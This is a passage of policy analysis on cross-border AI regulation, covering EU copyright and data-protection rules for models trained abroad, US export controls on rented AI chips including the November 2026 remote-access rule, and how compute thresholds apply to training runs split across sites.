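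A recital can't fill that gap by itself. The Court of Justice has repeatedly held that recitals are not binding and cannot justify departing from a law's articles. But they can help interpret an article that is open to more than one reading, as Article 53 arguably is. Article 53 specifically mentions opt-outs and applies to everyone who places a model on the market. A reading that gives the recital some effect would make respect for opt-outs a condition of selling in the EU, much as product rules can set standards for goods made abroad, but it would not turn the copying in Virginia into copyright infringement.

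That is probably the best way to reconcile the two laws, but it gives rights holders less than they might expect. The European Commission enforces Article 53, so a photographer can complain to it but cannot claim damages for infringement just because the developer's policy was poor. A foreign developer could also argue that the Union is regulating conduct abroad through a sentence that its legislators put only in a recital. The court would then have to decide whether the text of Article 53 supports the duty on its own.

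Complying with Article 53 does not protect a developer from a copyright claim. The Munich court held this in the Suno case, and Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* notes that the EU's voluntary code of practice for model developers contains the same warning. The published summary may be the most useful part of the duty for someone in Getty's position, because it can help show what a developer copied, though not necessarily where the copying took place.

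### When unlawful training affects later use

In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish data protection authority, the European Data Protection Board considered the related question of whether anyone can lawfully use a model if its developer broke the GDPR while training it. The Board distinguished three scenarios, none of which depends on the country of training.

In the first, the model still contains personal data and the developer itself deploys the model. Regulators have to decide case by case whether training and deployment serve separate purposes and how far the earlier breach affects the later use. If the developer's legal ground is "legitimate interests", its interests have to be weighed against those of the people concerned. Having obtained the data unlawfully counts against the developer in that weighing, but doesn't automatically make the deployment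 unlawful.

In the second case, the model contains personal data and a different company deploys it. Examples are a hospital that hosts a downloaded model and a developer who fine-tunes one without having seen the original data. The Board expects the deploying company to check appropriately whether the original developer trained the model unlawfully. It should consider where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has already found a breach. The check can be lighter where the risks to people are lower. The company would be in a weak position if it ignored a published finding against the original developer, but might not be if it asked sensible questions and got false answers.

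In the third case, the developer trains the model unlawfully but makes it anonymous before anyone deploys it. The earlier breach then does not affect whether later use of the model is lawful. The GDPR does not apply to that use if it involves no personal data, but a company that feeds in new personal data, such as customers' messages, needs a legal basis for those data.

The third scenario offers the clearest way to avoid the law, so the meaning of "anonymous" matters a great deal. Hamburg's data protection authority had argued in July 2024 that large language models store no personal data at all. The Board did not accept this as a general rule. It asks whether there is more than an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set, or obtain it through ordinary queries, using any means reasonably likely to be used. As in the Munich dispute over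 song lyrics, the answer depends partly on what a determined person can get out of the model.

### Does moving the training clean the data?

A company with an establishment in the EU gains little by sending European data to a foreign data centre in the hope of training a model free of European law, as in the third scenario. The GDPR still applies to that establishment's work, and sending the data abroad can also breach the transfer rules. TikTok's servers outside Europe did not protect it from the Irish fine.

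A foreign developer with no European office has a better argument that the GDPR does not apply. If it gathers Europeans' web pages for training while it has no product on sale in Europe, it can say that it is neither offering them anything nor monitoring them. Italy's regulator took a broader view when it fined OpenAI partly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis. The court in Rome annulled that decision because the case belonged in Ireland, so it did not rule on the regulator's view.

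If the foreign developer is right that the GDPR did not cover its training, a European company that later deploys the model could argue that there was no unlawful training for it to check. Opinion 28/2024 deals with training that broke the GDPR, and does not clearly cover training that fell outside it. But if the model can still reveal personal data, the European company is processing those data in Europe and needs its own legal basis. It would also have to answer requests from people to correct false information about them.

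If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to deploying it, but the same would be true of an anonymous model trained in Paris. The only legal benefit of training abroad is that it helps the developer avoid liability for the training itself. Training abroad also makes the training harder to investigate, which may matter more in practice.

### Ordering a company to delete a model

Regulators can also act against the model itself. Opinion 28/2024 accepts that a European authority may order a developer to erase an unlawfully assembled dataset or, where a milder measure would not be enough, the model. The United States has more experience with such orders, which the FTC has used in several settlements. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, and it is meant to stop a company from keeping the benefit of data it should not have had.

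In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo storage app that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The company had to delete the models and algorithms it had built with those pictures, as well as pictures from closed accounts. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built from data its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete the images its facial recognition system had gathered and anything developed from them, and to tell other companies that had received the material to do the same.

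Deletion orders like these deal with foreign training better than copyright does. They bind the company, so it has to delete its copies wherever it keeps them. A regulator who can show that the company took the data improperly doesn't have to prove which data centre ran the training. The Rite Aid order also covered part of the supply chain, though it relied on Rite Aid to pass the instruction on.

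All three American companies agreed to the orders, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could have imposed them. Their models were also small and specialised. Deleting a large general-purpose model because of a small part of its training data would destroy far more value, and a court might well consider it disproportionate. An order works only if the regulator can enforce it against the company, as the Dutch regulator found with Clearview AI.

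## How did export controls respond to chips rented in third countries?

Export controls can keep a developer from getting the chips to train a model, while fines, copyright claims and deletion orders apply once the model exists. The American controls apply to advanced AI chips even after they are shipped abroad. Until November 2026, however, they covered where the chips went but not who used them over the internet, so a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in Malaysia, Indonesia or Japan.

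### Why a rule about shipments left renting open

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, introduced its main restrictions on AI chips on 7 October 2022 and tightened them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Whether a company needs a licence to ship a chip depends on what the chip can do, which country it is going to and who will receive it. The same applies to a reexport, which takes a chip from one foreign country to another, and to an in-country transfer, in which the chip stays in a foreign country but gets a new user or purpose.

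The rules measure a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP). This is roughly the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Under the 2023 rule, a TPP of 4,800 was enough to put a chip in the most strictly controlled class.

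Someone who rents an H100 over the internet receives the results of its calculations, but the chip doesn't move. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS said that its rules did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that American export controls therefore did not stop data centres from serving customers in countries to which shipping the chips required a licence.

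The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed part of this gap on 17 November 2023. It began requiring a licence to send advanced chips anywhere abroad for a business if the business or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or "Country Group D:5". That group comprises the countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS gives the example of a Chinese cloud company with a data centre in another country. Under the rule, Alibaba could not fill its own data centre in Malaysia with H100s without BIS's approval, but it could still rent H100s from a Malaysian company that owned them.

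### What Chinese companies rented

Chinese companies were renting restricted chips before the 2025 cases attracted attention. According to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, the speech recognition company iFlytek used cloud companies and other third parties to access Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100.

In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur that March, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. The engineers meant to train a model there and take it back to China. Sending so much data over the internet would have been slow and might have drawn attention.

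In November 2025, the same newspaper reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia as a customer of the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat. Indosat had bought the servers for about $100 million from Aivres, a server maker that had bought the chips from Nvidia. In December, the Financial Times reported that Tencent, the owner of WeChat, was using Blackwell chips in Japan through a $1.2 billion contract with the Japanese company Datasection. The Financial Times had reported a month earlier that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia, mostly on capacity leased from non-Chinese owners.

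These arrangements appear to have been legal at the time under BIS's published reading of its rules. Companies outside China owned the chips and could buy them without an American licence, and the Chinese customers only used them. In a May 2025 policy statement, however, BIS had warned that a seller could need a licence if it knew that a data centre would use the chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. The newspaper reports did not establish any such use.

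Renting differs from smuggling, which means taking chips to China without the required licence. American officials suspect the Singapore company Megaspeed of passing on Nvidia chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Megaspeed made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China. If so, the old rules already covered that conduct, and the difficulty was detecting it. The government could have no rule against a rental even if it knew everything about the contract.

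### Four attempts before November 2026

The first broad response was BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for close allies and limits on how many chips most other countries could receive. Those limits would have made renting harder indirectly, by leaving fewer chips to rent in countries such as Malaysia. The rule also put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

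The chip industry and several American allies objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Companies in Malaysia and Indonesia that weren't Chinese-owned could therefore keep buying chips without a licence. The control on model weights lapsed too, although the Commerce Department found other grounds for applying export controls to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

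On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet, as well as chip shipments. *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) attributes the bill partly to a perceived gap in BIS's powers. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, Wise (2026) expects that cloud companies will need to check foreign customers more closely and keep records of individual transactions if the bill becomes law. The Senate has its own version, S. 3519.

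In the same week, BIS made it easier for Chinese companies to buy some chips outright. It would now judge applications to export chips to China case by case if the chips had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second (Federal Register, 2026). Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory, meets both conditions, while its Blackwell B200 meets neither. The Chinese buyer must carry out know-your-customer checks to avoid giving unauthorised users remote access. Reexports to China still face a presumption of denial, so a data centre in Singapore can't easily sell its used H200s to a Chinese company.

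This policy is somewhat at odds with the effort to stop rentals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access a "path of least resistance" for companies that cannot get chips shipped to them. It also warns that the H200 sales give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have. A Chinese developer that can buy H200s for a data centre at home has less need to rent H100s in Malaysia, though it would still want to rent Blackwells.

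The fourth response, in May 2026, only restated an old rule. The AI Diffusion Rule had absorbed the 2023 headquarters test into its new worldwide licence requirement, so when BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, some companies asked whether the test still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did, so a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary still needed a licence. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) interprets the guidance the same way. The guidance did not restrict rentals, and it stated that, "until further notice", "bona fide" data centre operators need not stop using the chips they had.

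### The rule of November 2026

The further notice, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), came less than six months later and took effect on 19 November. It is an "interim final rule", meaning it applies at once and BIS takes comments afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027. Following an executive order, it uses the term "super intelligence" for AI throughout.

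The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS will still have to interpret the rule and handle the licence applications.

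The rule regulates the supply of chips to data centres that rent out computing power, but does not treat the rental itself as an export. A company now needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to a company covered by the headquarters test. That test is the same as in 2023, but it now applies to the data centre's customers as well as to whoever receives the chips. Tencent's subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia both count as Chinese. "Indirect" access also counts, so putting a reseller between the data centre and Tencent does not remove the need for a licence.

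In American export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and officials can infer it from a deliberate failure to ask. The rule also requires chip exporters and data centres to do "robust due diligence" on who owns or controls their customers. If a company with no history orders a thousand chips, an operator can't protect itself by leaving the ownership section of the form blank. BIS would have a harder case against an operator that made reasonable checks but was given false documents by the customer.

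The licence requirement applies above 12 million units of aggregate TPP. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this total can be reached in a single data centre or across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If linked sites were not counted together, an operator could spread one customer's work over several neighbouring buildings and keep each below the limit. Two unconnected data centres with different owners would apparently still count separately, and neither owner would necessarily know about the other's contract.

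The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. Suppose a Malaysian operator bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 to serve local banks, and in 2027 it wants to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Shenzhen. This change of purpose counts as an in-country transfer even though the chips stay where they are. The operator must get a licence itself, even if it played no part in the original export. Putting the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't remove this requirement. American export rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American parts, but according to Morrison Foerster, nobody who knows about the prohibited use can rely on that exemption.

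Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions". For a business that needs new chips every few years to stay competitive, losing access to them could be worse than a fine. BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule doesn't ban all large rentals to Chinese companies.

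The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) notes that the customer must use the computing power only for this purpose and that the exemption carries reporting duties. ByteDance, whose business depends on recommending videos, could benefit considerably. But the exemption may be one of the hardest parts of the rule to police, because the same chips can train a language model and a cloud company often can't see which of the two a customer is doing.

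The other main part of the rule requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser. Companies with an American headquarters or parent don't need the licence if the exporter files reports (monthly, according to Stan). Japan is not on the list, so a supplier to Datasection would need a licence only because of a customer such as Tencent.

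BIS also warned that it may restrict imports from countries whose governments tolerate evasion, require more licences for them or downgrade their standing under the export rules. It can put individual companies on the Entity List, a blacklist of buyers who generally need a licence. The United States has no power to search a data centre in Johor, but these measures can give the Malaysian government a reason to search it.

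The licence requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so it doesn't obviously cover an American data centre operator that buys chips at home and rents them to a Chinese company. The Remote Access Security Act would address this more directly, because it concerns access to the chips wherever they are. The Institute for Security and Technology says the bill is aimed at some forms of foreign access to computing power hosted in the United States.

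### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

Dividing 12 million by the H100's TPP of about 15,800 gives about 760 chips, or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, can do about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 B200s reach the threshold. The table shows the same calculation for some real clusters.

| Cluster | Approximate TPP | Compared with the threshold |
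|---|---|---|
| 256 A100s, used for the first version of Stable Diffusion | 1.3 million | About a tenth |
| 2,048 H800s, which DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model | 32 million | Nearly three times |
| 300 servers in Malaysia, if each held eight H100s | 38 million | About three times |
| INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips, if each matched a B200 | 83 million | About seven times |

The threshold therefore exempts university groups and most small companies but covers the rentals that prompted the rule. It is also well below what leading developers use. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s without a licence, which is plenty for fine-tuning a large model or running a modest chatbot.

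The limit is fixed in TPP, so it takes fewer chips to reach it with each new generation. TPP measures the computing power available at one time, but how much training a customer can do also depends on how long the chips run. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on how operators add up linked sites. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity they rent to Chinese customers from the rest.

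### Were the earlier rentals legal after all?

BIS set a rule for the future and, according to Morrison Foerster, also made "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of data centres that had given Chinese companies remote access before November. Those assertions matter to Indosat, Datasection and their suppliers because a later rule change doesn't make an earlier violation of export law lawful.

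These companies' best defence is the opinions of 2009 and 2014. BIS had told the public for years that supplying computing power was outside its rules, and businesses planned around that. If large rentals had always needed a licence, BIS would hardly have needed a new rule to require one. The 90-day period also suggests that existing services could lawfully continue for a while, though it could equally mean that BIS chose not to enforce the law immediately.

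The government could still challenge some of the rentals. The 2023 test applied to chips sent abroad "for" a company headquartered in China, and that word could cover more than ownership. If an Indonesian company ordered 2,000 chips only because a Shanghai company had agreed to rent all of them for several years, the government could argue that the chips were for the Shanghai company and that the exporter needed a licence to ship them. This argument concerns the sale of the chips, so it does not contradict the opinions on cloud computing. It would be much weaker against an ordinary cloud company that bought chips for many customers and later found that some of those customers were Chinese.

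The May 2026 guidance partly supports both sides. Under it, bona fide operators did not have to stop using their chips as long as their activities otherwise complied with the rules, but it also referred companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations. No court has settled the question. Retrospective penalties would be hard to justify for operators who relied on BIS's published opinions, but an exporter who designed a sale around a single Chinese customer took a larger risk.

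### Objections to the rule

The most immediate objection is economic. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, writes that the crackdown could "snuff out" Southeast Asia's data centre boom. Malaysia alone has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Supporters of the rule can rightly reply that the remote access provisions would not harm a data centre with no large Chinese customers. But if a Malaysian company owns that data centre, it still needs a licence for its chips under the provisions on the five countries, while an American competitor nearby does not. The objection is therefore much stronger against the country licences than against the restriction on rentals.

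Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticizes BIS for not giving country-by-country evidence for choosing the five countries. BIS may have intelligence it can't publish. Still, a government that has to explain the rule to its own companies would find it easier to cooperate if it knew what it had done wrong or how to get off the list.

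Enforcement is a more serious problem. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted one BIS export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The old rules required officials to find out where chips were, which an inspector can check by visiting a building and counting them. The new rule also requires them to find out who is using the chips, which an inspector can't see on a visit. The company in the Malaysian case reportedly rented its servers through a locally registered firm, which made its Chinese ownership harder to spot.

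BIS has responded by making exporters and data centres do most of the checking. They have customer contracts, payment records and usage logs that no inspector could gather alone, and large operators have a lot to lose if BIS cuts off their supply of chips. This will probably work well with a listed company such as Indosat, but less well with a small operator set up to serve one customer. Such an operator may not care about its future access to chips if it has already bought the ones it needs.

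Some critics of remote access controls argue that rentals gave the United States information and leverage. A chip in Malaysia is held by a company that may answer American questions and can end the service if the customer turns out to be working for the Chinese military. Once a chip is in Shenzhen, nobody outside China can provide that information or cut off the customer. But rentals give the United States this advantage only if someone checks who the customers are. Operators had little duty to do so before November, and under the new rule they have to tell BIS about large Chinese customers to get a licence. BIS could learn more than it did before if it grants some of the licences with reporting conditions, but if it refuses nearly all of them, it will lose both the information and the option of cutting the customers off later.

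Chinese companies that can't rent Nvidia chips may also buy more chips from Huawei and other domestic makers. That would give those makers money and experience, and over time it could make American controls as a whole less effective. Supporters of the restriction reply that China already wants to replace American chips and will support its own industry whatever the United States does. Chinese factories also can't yet make enough advanced chips to meet demand, so a company that loses access to rented Blackwells will probably have less computing power for some years. The restriction can therefore slow Chinese developers in the short term but strengthen their suppliers in the long term. Which effect matters more depends largely on how important the next few years of AI development are.

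The H200 policy weakens the case for the rule more than any of these objections does. BIS says it limits rentals because Chinese companies could use American chips to train advanced models for military and intelligence work. They could also do that with chips sold to China, where the United States would know even less about who was using them. BIS can answer that it excludes Blackwells from the relaxed policy and reviews each H200 sale. But if BIS approves many of those sales, it will have difficulty explaining why 800 H100s in a Malaysian data centre are a greater risk.

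### Reactions since November

China's Commerce Ministry warned on 17 November that it would take countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, but did not say what they would be. It could use its blocking rules, as it already has in the Nuctech case. If it ordered Chinese companies not to disclose to foreign data centres their ownership or their use of rented chips, the operators could not complete the checks BIS requires and would have to turn those customers away.

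Singapore said it did not condone companies using their connection with the country to get round other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Its minister Josephine Teo said the government was discussing the licences with American officials and was still investigating Megaspeed (Stan, 2026, *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*).

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators on 18 November to comply with the US chip export rule. The next day, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls for clearer guidance and for help with the licences. By 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

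The rule does almost the opposite, since American companies are the ones exempt from the country licence. The United States can refuse a licence without Malaysia's consent, because the chips come from suppliers that follow American law, but it needs Malaysian help to find out who is using the chips already there. If Malaysia declines to investigate data centres with Chinese or other foreign investors, BIS will have to rely on what the operators tell it or carry out its threat against a country where American companies have invested heavily.

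## Can a compute threshold catch a training run spread over several countries?

The November 2026 chip rule applies above a certain amount of computing power. Laws on the most advanced AI models also use thresholds, but these are based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act starts at 10²⁶. Neither threshold depends on where the chips are, so on paper a run split between four countries counts the same as a run in one building. In practice, someone has to know the total across all the sites to tell whether the run passed the threshold.

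Lawmakers would rather regulate a model by what it can do, but Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that developers often learn this only after training or even after release. Developers have to plan a run's computing power in advance, so they can report it before the run begins. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies, which can't afford runs that large.

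### Counting the operations

Training compute can be estimated from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do each second. Real runs fall well short of it, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

Take 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly the number at which the November chip rule begins to require a licence. Each can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If they run at 40% of peak for a year, which is about 31.5 million seconds, the total is:

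760 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴

That is just under the EU threshold and about a tenth of California's.

The answer depends on the precision of the arithmetic. An H100 can do twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the same chips could do about 1.9 × 10²⁵ in the same year, nearly double the EU threshold. TPP, the measure in the chip rule, accounts for precision, but the training thresholds count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. An inspector who had only a year of chip records could not tell whether this run crossed the EU threshold.

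Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, is a real case for comparison. It planned to train a model for about three months on 11 Nvidia systems, which hold 792 newer chips in total, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). The project estimated the run at 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) puts the share of peak performance used at 21.5%, well below the 40% in the example above. With these figures, the formula gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations for 90 days.

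Another method estimates compute from the model's size and the amount of text it trains on. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. Marin's model has 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion for any one token, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Six times 23 billion parameters times the planned 18.75 trillion tokens is about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the project's estimate.

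The EU accepts both methods, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. One uses the data centre's records and the other uses the developer's, so an auditor with access to both sets can check one method against the other.

### How distant sites share a run

In ordinary training, each group of chips works through different examples, then the groups combine their corrections to the weights before going on. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* says this happens several times a second. Each set of corrections is about as large as the model, so developers put the chips in one building with very fast connections.

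Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long training would take over home internet connections with an upload speed of 60 megabits a second. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, each exchange of data between machines would take about eight days. Training would need about 235,000 exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years.

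The main solution is to exchange corrections less often. In a method called DiLoCo, developed at Google DeepMind, every site has its own copy of the model and trains it alone for a number of steps. It then works out how far its weights have moved from the shared starting point. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) writes the average over M sites as:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

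Here θ_start is the set of weights all sites share at the start of the round, and θ_m is site m's set at the end. The system uses Δ to update the shared model, and the sites start the next round from the result. According to Epoch AI, sites can train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic by a factor of up to 500. They can cut it further by rounding the numbers they send or by sending only the largest changes.

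The copies drift apart between exchanges, and this gets worse as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight lowers the model's quality as much as losing a third of the compute. By a rough extrapolation, a run across 10,000 sites would need six times the compute of a central run to produce an equally good model. This helps regulators slightly, because a widely scattered run will have a weaker model than a central run would when it crosses a given compute threshold.

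Sites can also divide the model instead of the data. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each participant holds one of seven consecutive stages of the model and passes its results to the next stage. No participant ever has all the weights.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out. In this later phase of training, a model attempts many problems and training software rewards its better answers. Distant machines can produce the attempts independently and don't need the newest version of the model. Epoch AI says one such run, INTELLECT-2, used more than 800 machines or groups of machines.

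### The largest public demonstrations

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from communities that pool computers over the internet. NVIDIA and Google have both tested the corporate approach, and *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes Google's test. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest internet run in the table and also gives the figures for the earlier INTELLECT-1.

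| Demonstration | Parameters | Sites | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, Nemotron-4 | 340 billion | Two data centres about 1,000 km apart, with some 3,000 chips in all | Over 96% of the speed at a single site |
| Google, Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | Four US regions | Over 20 times as fast as conventional synchronisation |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight chips | Training 94.5% of the time |
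| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 groups of eight chips | Training 82.1% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (Agora) | 8.6 billion | 330 contributors' machines, mostly consumer hardware | 63% of the efficiency of a central cluster |

The last column mixes several measures. Covenant-72B's 94.5% is the share of time participants spent training, since they trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged results for 70 seconds. It is not the share of peak speed their chips reached. NVIDIA's figure is a vendor's result for its own software and measures speed, not the quality of a finished model. In Google's comparison of quality, models trained with its method scored 64.1% on average, against 64.4% for conventional training.

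None of the internet runs comes close to the thresholds. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations by the six-operations rule, or a twentieth of the EU threshold, and Pluralis-8B took far less. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the biggest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. It also estimated that a data centre drawing a gigawatt could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations, some 6,000 times Covenant-72B's total. Meta already has a cluster on that scale, and *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) credits it with making Meta's Muse models possible.

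Epoch AI found that internet runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest central runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the organisers can find enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. A network with as much hardware as Bitcoin's could train a model at the 2025 frontier. Epoch AI therefore thinks that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but that they probably won't reach the frontier this decade. Even the Folding@home figure, however, is twice the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Another twentyfold increase would have taken an internet run above that threshold by the end of 2026, but neither Covenant-72B nor Pluralis-8B came close.

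Large companies are much closer to splitting frontier runs, and some have already done it. Google trained its first Gemini model at several sites (Lockwood, *Multicluster training*). Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centres. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI finds that a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites is feasible, but expects developers to build bigger single sites first.

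These companies have no technical need to put the sites in different countries, but they could. In a small test described in CNCF's *Breaking the single datacenter assumption* (2026), engineers combined chips in Quebec and Atlanta and controlled them from servers in Frankfurt.

### What a threshold has to add up

A threshold that applies to a single data centre would miss a training run split between several. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set one threshold for models and another for computing clusters. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, wherever the chips were. Companies also had to report large computing clusters, but a cluster included only machines in one data centre, so a company with the same number of chips spread over three cities might have had no cluster to report. The November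 chip rule avoids this problem by counting "linked data centers" together.

The EU and California both count training compute per model, so if one subsidiary trains a model in Ireland and another continues the training in Singapore, the total is the same as if one company had done everything. California also uses a separate revenue test to determine which developers have the heaviest duties, and that test includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates.

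Developers now keep training models long after the first run, so the rules also have to cover later work. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, published in July with an annex on estimating compute, the total includes the initial training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (text that another model writes for the new one to learn from). PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that developers have to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it, so they have to estimate their compute before training ends. California's law also counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes the developer makes after the original run.

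Fine-tuning by an unrelated company is harder to deal with. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, under the guidelines, such a company generally becomes responsible as a provider if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A company that adapts a downloaded model often can't find out the original figure, so the guidelines supply fixed numbers instead. The one-third test protects the many small firms that make minor changes. But several such firms in different countries could each improve the same model without any of them becoming responsible for it, and there might be nobody tracking the total compute used.

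The EU and California therefore differ less in how they add up compute than in where they set the threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is well above the EU threshold and below California's, regardless of how many countries its developer used.

### Who would notice?

A gigawatt data centre is impossible to hide because it needs its own power supply, cooling and thousands of scarce chips. Splitting a frontier run between several such sites would not make it much easier to hide. Epoch AI considers large data centres joined by dedicated fibre easy to track too, and only a handful of companies can afford them.

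A run near the EU threshold is much less conspicuous. The 760 H100s in the worked example draw about a megawatt, which is ordinary for a commercial data centre. If a developer rented them from hosts in three countries, each host would see one medium-sized customer and might not know that the developer was renting more elsewhere. The network traffic might not stand out either, since the figures for Covenant-72B are based on connections of at most 500 megabits a second, which many homes have.

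The developer and some of its staff know how much compute the training run used in total. Outsiders would have to work it out by combining chip sales, rental records and information about who really owns the customers in every country involved, which is why several governments have considered making cloud companies report large jobs.

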